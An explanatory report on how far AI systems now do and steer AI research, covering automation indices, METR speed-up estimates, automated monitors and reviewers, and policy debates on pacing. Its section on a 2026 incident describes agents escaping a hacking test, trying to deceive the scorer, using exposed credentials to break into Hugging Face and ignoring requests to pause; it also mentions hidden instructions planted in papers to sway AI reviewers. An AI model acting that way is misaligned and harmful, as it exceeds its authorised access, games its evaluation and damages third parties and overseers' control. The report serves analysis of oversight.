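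Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Anthropic, its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected this order, describing engineering as easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

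Machines therefore do much of the work. It is harder to tell from the companies' figures who makes the choices, and the best-known figure is easy to misunderstand.

### What "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index, which showed that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The word comes from a scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal for tracking automation task by task:

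- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up.
- **2, assists:** AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together.
- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
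- **5, autonomous:** AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

If a researcher asks Claude to find out why training runs keep crashing, reads its answer and approves the fix, Claude has led the task, but the researcher chose the question and accepted the result. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or 4, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, where AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy the solution by itself.

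Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, and could have erred in either direction. Researchers make many decisions in conversation without recording them, which would make Claude's share look too large. They also sign off on work they barely read, and a rater might count that as supervision, which would make Claude's share look too small. A constant bias would distort the level of 26% more than the rise from under 1%, so the rise is more trustworthy.

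Even a perfect rating would measure AI's share of the work, not its share of the influence. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six groups, one of which, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into the same groups. Output grew in every group between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

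OpenAI's measurement is weak evidence that people still do the steering, because it counts tokens, the small units of text that models produce, and a decision takes very few of them. An agent's advice to abandon a method may fit in one sentence and redirect a month of work, while the code for the experiment runs to thousands of lines. Steering would therefore be a small share of agents' output even if they did all of it. A more useful measure would be how often agents recommend a change of direction and how often researchers follow the advice.

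### The six decisions inside AI companies

The table sorts what the two companies report by the six steering decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What machines already do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing aims | People | Help to produce more ideas than the staff can pursue |
| Allocating resources | People set priorities and decide what to scale up | Start further agents, which use computing |
| Planning the work | People and machines | Choose the method, and sometimes design every experiment |
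| Judging results | People and machines | Review code, score finished tasks and rate the level of automation |
| Releasing | People decide whether to deploy a model | Check code before it enters the codebase |
| Stopping | People halt training and projects | Block individual actions by agents |

People still share in the planning. At OpenAI, over the six months the company examined, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

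AI systems do more of the judging than the companies' general statements suggest. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether its agents' tasks succeeded, although it says that people judge which ideas and results to pursue. That may well be true of the big decisions. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for defects. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Another Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded. By its assessments, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks was 76% in May 2026.

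Each of these uses is sensible on its own, but together they mean that Claude writes code, reviews it, scores the work and rates how much of the work Claude leads. If Claude has a blind spot about what good code looks like, it could miss the same fault at every step. The remedy is human review, but that is slow and has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which gives the company a reason to do less of it.

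Machines now also decide which actions by AI agents to stop. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Machines then select about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, for a person to see.

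No staff could read all that, so some filter is unavoidable. Anthropic's managers can also switch off the whole platform without waiting for a transcript, but they would base that decision largely on what the filter had passed on.

People still choose the aims of research, but AI systems influence which options they consider. Anthropic describes an explosion of ideas, tools and simulations since its staff began working with highly capable models. If AI agents come to write most research proposals, managers could still reject them all, but they would have trouble asking for an option that the proposals left out.

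### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The pressure on these human decisions depends on how fast the surrounding research moves. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, but its estimates of the speed-up then rose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites two of the company's system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. One gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later one gave about 1.7.

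The newest figure comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. METR found that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure is higher than Anthropic's own 1.7 because it includes the scores of unreleased models. Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

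If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, it accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase from 1 to 1.9. That is a speed-up to about 1.7 times, still short of a doubling. METR's central estimate and Anthropic's earlier finding can both be right, but the uncertainty is too large to rely on the difference. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

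Other measures give much larger numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had similarly concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

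Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the amount of code written at Anthropic to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. If the code is as good as before and no more verbose, Kwa calculates, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

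By the bottleneck formula, a 12-fold gain on some of the work is consistent with a 1.9-fold gain overall if nearly half of the process did not speed up at all.

Anthropic staff told METR that research at the company advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised the conclusion in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could accelerate further by default.

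Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish agrees that this makes the report harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR accepts no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research.

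The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. It may be a poor guide to performance on messy work without a clear measure of success, such as choosing a research direction.

### Tests in which agents did the research

Experiments can separate the choices made by AI agents from those made by people more cleanly than company records can. In each of the following tests, agents made some decisions and people made others.

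In the simplest case, Anthropic gives each new Claude model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance. Claude then proposes a change, runs the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so Mythos Preview surpassed people at this task, though it had no part in choosing the goal. Anthropic cautions against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a gain in real training, because the figure depends on how inefficient the starting code is.

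A second experiment, also published in April 2026, gave agents far more freedom. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score runs between two reference points. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when people train it on correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that a method closes:

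$$\frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the performance floor and ceiling in roughly a week. The AI agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the floor were 60% correct answers and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% correct and the agents' 79.4%. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

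The contest was unequal, since two people on ordinary hours work about 80 hours in a week. It is still the strongest of these results, because the agents planned a whole research project. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rule. The winning approach also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, possibly because the agents found methods that suited the test better than the underlying problem. When agents can pursue any score this hard, whoever writes the scoring rule has most of the influence over the direction of the research.

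Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated whether the person or the model had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64%.

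The researchers had chosen badly in all 129 cases, so a good model should often beat them. Anthropic therefore repeated the test with 127 moments in which the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Let $p$ be the share of moments at which a researcher is about to go wrong. A model with these two success rates would win more than half of all comparisons only if

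$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p) > 0.5,$$

which requires $p$ to exceed about 68%. Anyone who is wrong that often would presumably have noticed. A researcher would do better to follow their own judgement and consult the model when stuck, but this requires them to recognise a detour from the inside, which is the hard part. The judge was also a Claude model, and it might have favoured the kind of step that Claude would take.

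In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did all the engineering and people judged the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers' original authors assessed the agents' two studies and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to see whether the choice of model mattered, and the outcome was similar.

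Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions themselves, which may have made them hard to please. They also knew the questions better than any other reviewer could. The agents did well in the Anthropic experiments, where success was measured by a fixed score or judged by another Claude, but failed here, where the people who had asked the questions judged the work. Whether AI is found capable of research therefore depends partly on who judges it. The difference also fits Anthropic's own account, in which Claude executes a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people do but remains much worse at choosing goals.

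None of these tests let agents choose the research question. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with major new ideas arriving years apart. That is a good reason to think research could go quickly without machine judgement, but not a reason to think people would stop choosing its aims. If anything, each human choice would have a greater effect, because much more work would follow from it.

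### Whether people could take the work back

People at AI companies can still stop the AI systems, as OpenAI did with some of its training in 2026, but it is less certain that they could continue the research without those systems.

One Anthropic employee said in May 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of what they have been doing. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers fix faulty experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. AI agents are probably better at this work, so it was reasonable to skip the sessions. But staff also learned from one another there, and the company would have to rebuild that way of learning if the agents became unavailable.

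These are anecdotes, and experienced programmers don't forget their trade in five months. The danger is greater for people who join now and never learn it. Langdon Winner's proposal to disconnect a technology for a while would suit an AI laboratory. A week of research without agents would show how much the staff can still do, and it would disrupt their work less now than in a few years.

OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model provide a partial test of what happens when people halt a line of AI research. In August the company required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. The following week, computing for models of that class fell by 59.2%, but staff quickly found other uses for the machines, and computing for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. From these figures, total computing in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by only about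 2%. Managers who halt one project can therefore change the direction of research while barely reducing the amount of it.

### Tools that narrow research without having aims

Outside AI companies, most scientists use AI as a tool for a particular job, such as predicting the shape of a protein. Such a tool can affect what scientists choose to study, even though it has no preference about what they should study.

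Suppose a chemist can work on either of two diseases. Other laboratories have tested a million compounds against the first and a few hundred against the second. A model learns well from the million results and poorly from the few hundred, so the chemist can expect to publish several papers on the first disease in the time it would take to publish one on the second. A chemist whose promotion depends on papers has a strong reason to choose the first. If everyone in the field freely chooses this way, research as a whole moves towards diseases that are already well studied.

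Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. Their colleague James Evans also co-wrote the hopeful account of a society of people and agents. They used a language model to find papers whose authors had used AI methods, among 41.3 million papers in six fields of natural science, including biology, medicine and physics. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

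They measured the range of topics by turning papers into lists of numbers, as Jiang and colleagues did with models' answers, and comparing how much space each sample of papers covered. The AI papers covered 4.63% less than the others. There was also 22% less engagement among papers that built on the same AI paper. Scientists seem to have concentrated on the same popular results without responding much to each other's work.

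A contraction of 4.63% is small compared with a threefold difference in output. It also compares two kinds of paper, so it doesn't measure whether science as a whole has become narrower. If AI lets a field publish 200 extra papers on popular topics without displacing any others, neglected topics still get as much research as before. Science loses breadth when the new papers use money and people that would otherwise have gone to other topics. That probably happens often, since research budgets don't grow just because papers become easier to write.

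The main rival explanation is that scientists who adopt AI were already different, perhaps with larger teams, more money or more ambition. If laboratories that publish six papers a year adopt AI and those that publish two do not, the adopters will have three times the output even if AI does nothing for them. The narrower range could have a similar cause, because AI methods suit subjects with plenty of data, and scientists may have been crowding into those subjects before the methods arrived. The threefold figure shouldn't be read as the effect of AI, and neither should the 4.63% narrowing without further evidence.

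Following the same scientists over time separates the two explanations better. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues estimated when individual authors began to write with language models, and compared their later output with that of similar authors who hadn't. Adopters posted about a third more papers on the main server for physics and computer science, and over 50% more on servers for biology and the social sciences. These gains are much smaller than the threefold gap, which suggests that existing differences between scientists explain a good part of it, although the two studies cover different kinds of AI.

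Kusumegi and colleagues also found that language models led scientists to a more diverse range of earlier work, which is evidence that AI does not narrow every part of research. A search assistant can bring up an obscure book, while a prediction tool draws its users towards large datasets. However, scientists who read widely can still choose the same topic as everyone else.

If the tools do narrow science, people could reverse the narrowing by ordinary means. A funder that wants research on the second disease can pay somebody to test a million compounds against it, after which the same tools will favour it too. People still make all six steering decisions here. Winner's term "drift" describes this situation better than "loss of control" does, at least while funders look at the whole field and not only at the papers it produces.

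### Machines among the reviewers

Scientists judge one another's results through peer review, in which specialists assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers now use AI for part of this work, often without the editors' knowledge.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences held after ChatGPT appeared. Their method looks for words that such models use unusually often. It gives an estimate for a whole set of reviews but can't identify which reviewers used a model. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, so some reviewers probably used a model because they were short of time.

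The share seems to have grown since. In November 2025, Pangram Labs examined the 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations and classified 21% as entirely machine-written. Pangram sells software for detecting AI text, so it benefits from reporting a high share, and any detector makes some mistakes.

Each paper had about four reviews. If the machine-written ones were spread at random, about 61% of papers received at least one, since $1 - 0.79^4 \approx 0.61$, and only about 3% received three or more. Machine reviewers could therefore have influenced most papers but rarely outvoted the human reviewers, provided the humans read the papers themselves.

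AI-assisted reviews can affect whether a paper is accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied the same conference two years earlier and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews. When an AI-assisted review and an ordinary review of the same paper gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time. For papers near the acceptance borderline, an AI-assisted review raised the chance of acceptance by an estimated 4.9 percentage points. The study compared similar papers and could not assign reviewers at random, so part of the effect may come from differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't.

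This evidence concerns scores and doesn't show that machine reviewers favour certain topics or methods. But authors have begun to write for machine reviewers. In July 2025, journalists at Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 institutions, telling any AI that read them to give a favourable review. The instructions were in white text or tiny print so that human reviewers would not see them.

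## Real cases of 2026: agents acting together and developers stopping them

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke out of a hacking test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. The incident shows what agents did when they could reach real systems, and how long people took to stop them. But a single accident can't establish how often such things happen, and nobody controlled the conditions, unlike in laboratory experiments on groups of agents.

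### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, and it ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

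The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. Late the next day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents on a shared internal service, and it asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

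The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and in their written reasoning they assumed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and others hoped that data stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. The next day the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and they later copied private records.

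Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were trying mainly to understand the scorer and less to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, but they had misunderstood it. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, and they could have submitted the flags they already had.

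### Coordination that nobody planned

OpenAI had not put any agent in charge of the others, but some took charge. About ten hours after the first message, an agent that had the same task as the board's founder but a larger computing budget took over the founder's notes. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents acting as "recruiters" persuaded others with little budget left to run experiments that helped the group but would probably make the agents running them fail their own tasks.

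Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier coordinator gave some orders but seemed to lose interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its own plan. Several agents therefore shaped the group's direction, and none could have set it alone.

This case resembles the multi-agent picture more closely than any of the laboratory experiments do, except that about 95% of the agents ran on the same unreleased model and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, the agents had different tasks and sometimes got in each other's way, so they weren't a single agency carrying out one plan. One complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

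The copies were also poor at restraining one another. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents active on the board to over 90% once one agent confirmed a way in. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Others rejected a plan to ask a dataset's owner for access by email. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The objections changed some tactics but did not stop the group.

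The models' coordination was less spontaneous than it looks. OpenAI didn't plan it, but it had trained the models to cooperate on some tasks, and it believes they carried that behavior over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. It also found that training had reinforced increasingly complex forms of cheating.

The number of agents mattered as well, because behaviour that is very rare in one agent can be almost certain to appear somewhere in a large group. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has an independent chance of 1 in 10,000 of starting a message board that others can find. The chance that at least one does so is

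$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

A trial with a hundred agents would have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. If a safeguard achieved the same reduction in the example, the chance of a message board appearing would fall to about 3% per test. A company that ran 23 tests of that size would still have a roughly even chance of seeing at least one.

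### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became famous in early 2026, looked like a much larger case of agents organising themselves. In *The Silicon Interior*, published by Antikythera, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas counted 1.5 million agents, nearly a hundred for every human observer. The agents founded a parody religion called "Crustafarianism", debated their own rights and suggested setting up private channels. Spam overwhelmed the site in little more than a week.

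Evans and his co-writers, who also wrote the hopeful account of a society of people and agents, consider Moltbook an early sign of such a society. They suggest that agents can quickly develop their own norms against behaviour such as spamming, but any such norms among Moltbook's agents did not save the site.

It is also unclear how much the agents did on their own. The essay describes the participants as "agents + human users in dizzying hybrids". A person could tell an agent to invent a religion, and its posts might look the same as if it had invented one unprompted. The ratio of a hundred to one implies about 15,000 human observers for the 1.5 million accounts. If those people also ran the agents, the society had far fewer independent members than accounts.

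The evidence from the Hugging Face attack is much better on this point because the investigators had the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning, and knew what task OpenAI had given the agents. To measure autonomy on Moltbook, a researcher would need the owners' instructions as well as the public posts.

### Stopping agents that nobody has noticed

OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but for most of the attack nobody responsible for security there knew there was a reason to. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first known message for others during training on 12 May. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month, but the people who handled the next warning didn't realise how important this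 was. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service they were using as a message board. The security team repaired and rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed.

Much of the attack seems to have ended by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Some agents then turned to OpenAI's own network, where an alert exposed them on 19 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

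OpenAI's alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers and 68 days after the first message. In McGill University's *OpenAI safety test exposes gaps in AI governance* (2026), Simon Blanchette warns that a proposed American "kill switch" for dangerous models would work only if developers first detected that a system had escaped. The shutdown code that Stuart Russell wants would also depend on developers detecting the escape.

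OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the attack, and the next incident may look different. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. These would be faster, but OpenAI would be delegating part of the decision to stop to software because people were too slow to make it.

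People also depended on machines to find out what had happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The investigators found no deliberate lying but couldn't rule it out. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small entries that the attacking agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer.

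OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say that any important removal is noted in it. OpenAI also decided which period they could examine (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The number of messages is therefore more certain than the agents' motives, and the investigation can't show how common such behaviour is at OpenAI.

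### What developers stopped, and when

After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff worked on security and ran smaller tests.

Anthropic paused work for similar reasons. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

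OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

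OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer stopping before the public was harmed. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of its capabilities.

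A model can do harm even if it is never released to the public. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research, and OpenAI never intended to release it. This weakens a suggestion by Elon Musk, who said that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies that did this could still have accidents in their own laboratories, and their internal models could still speed up the next round of research.

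Competitors did not stop together. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in August, but each was responding to its own accidents. Days after OpenAI paused again in September, Google announced its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

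The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, says that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main reason they don't. The pauses support his claim that people can shut AI off, at least for a single company over a short period. A developer that pauses for two weeks loses about 4% of a year's work. We can't tell from these pauses whether any company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. A company might refuse out of fear of its rivals as much as greed.

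### Asking governments for a slower pace

Many people inside the companies agreed that they could not slow down alone. In late July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A day later, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

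The letter asked the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It did not call for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. The five-step argument depends on this same competition. The companies have an interest in blaming competition for their own decisions, but the endorsement at least shows that they think coordination is possible.

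Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and a more capable group of agents could do much more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well.

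His plan has three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

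Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Outside evaluators could have helped in May, when one team at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages and the people responsible for security hadn't understood them. But evaluators who can report a problem may not have the authority to stop the work.

The other two steps need governments, which responded badly. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for this, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on a plan partly designed to keep it behind by restricting its access to advanced chips.

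In November, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on choices by developers and governments. He proposed principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic tries to set an example of responsible development while racing towards superintelligence, which encourages other companies to race too.

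METR found that month that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled since October 2025, which makes the tension obvious. The company was already moving fast when Amodei gave his advice in his first essay. But most of the period METR measured came before that essay, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored him.

### Loss of control or failed security

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter rejected this claim in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They see the attack as "a gross failure of security governance" and, like Singh, object to calling the agents rogue because this excuses the company.

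They argue that a language model cannot change itself while it is running, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards and had learned nothing. They also argue that agents have no goals of their own and act on the goals people give them.

Both points count against calling the attack a singularity, but they predate the detailed reports of August. Although the model did not learn, the group did, because agents stored their discoveries on the board and others built on them. The founder's successor started from the founder's notes. OpenAI had supplied the original goal of passing the test, but the agents adopted further goals from one another. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and worked on whatever might help the group. No person had given them the goal of getting into Hugging Face.

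Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees with Riemer and Peter about where the blame belongs. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. She adds that talk of autonomous machines makes OpenAI's products look powerful. The missed warnings and the monitoring that OpenAI hadn't turned on support her. But OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Ordinary precautions might therefore not have been enough without someone watching the agents.

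CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of security as of alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human aims. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes on Planned Obsolescence that the attack is a major warning shot and might be the last one.

Bad security can cause a loss of control, so an incident can involve both. Chin and colleagues define control as setting goals and reliably achieving them. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking ability without letting them hack anyone else. It failed, and so lost control of the test, because its security was poor.

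The loss of control was also narrow and temporary. For a few days, the agents planned their own work, divided up their computing and judged one another's results. People, not the agents, decided what OpenAI would develop next when they later moved staff to security work and held back the largest training run.

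## What experts and forecasters expect

After the incidents of 2026, people at the AI companies still decided what to develop next. Nobody can observe yet whether they will still decide in 2030, so the evidence is people's judgements. Most of these are about what machines will be able to do, and few are about who will then make the decisions.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents answered in December 2024, before most of the AI agents that now do research existed. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which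 publish less than they used to.

AI Impacts asks survey respondents when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But the combined answer for automating every occupation was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should nearly coincide. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

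Another question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The answers depend as much on who responds as on how the question is worded. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

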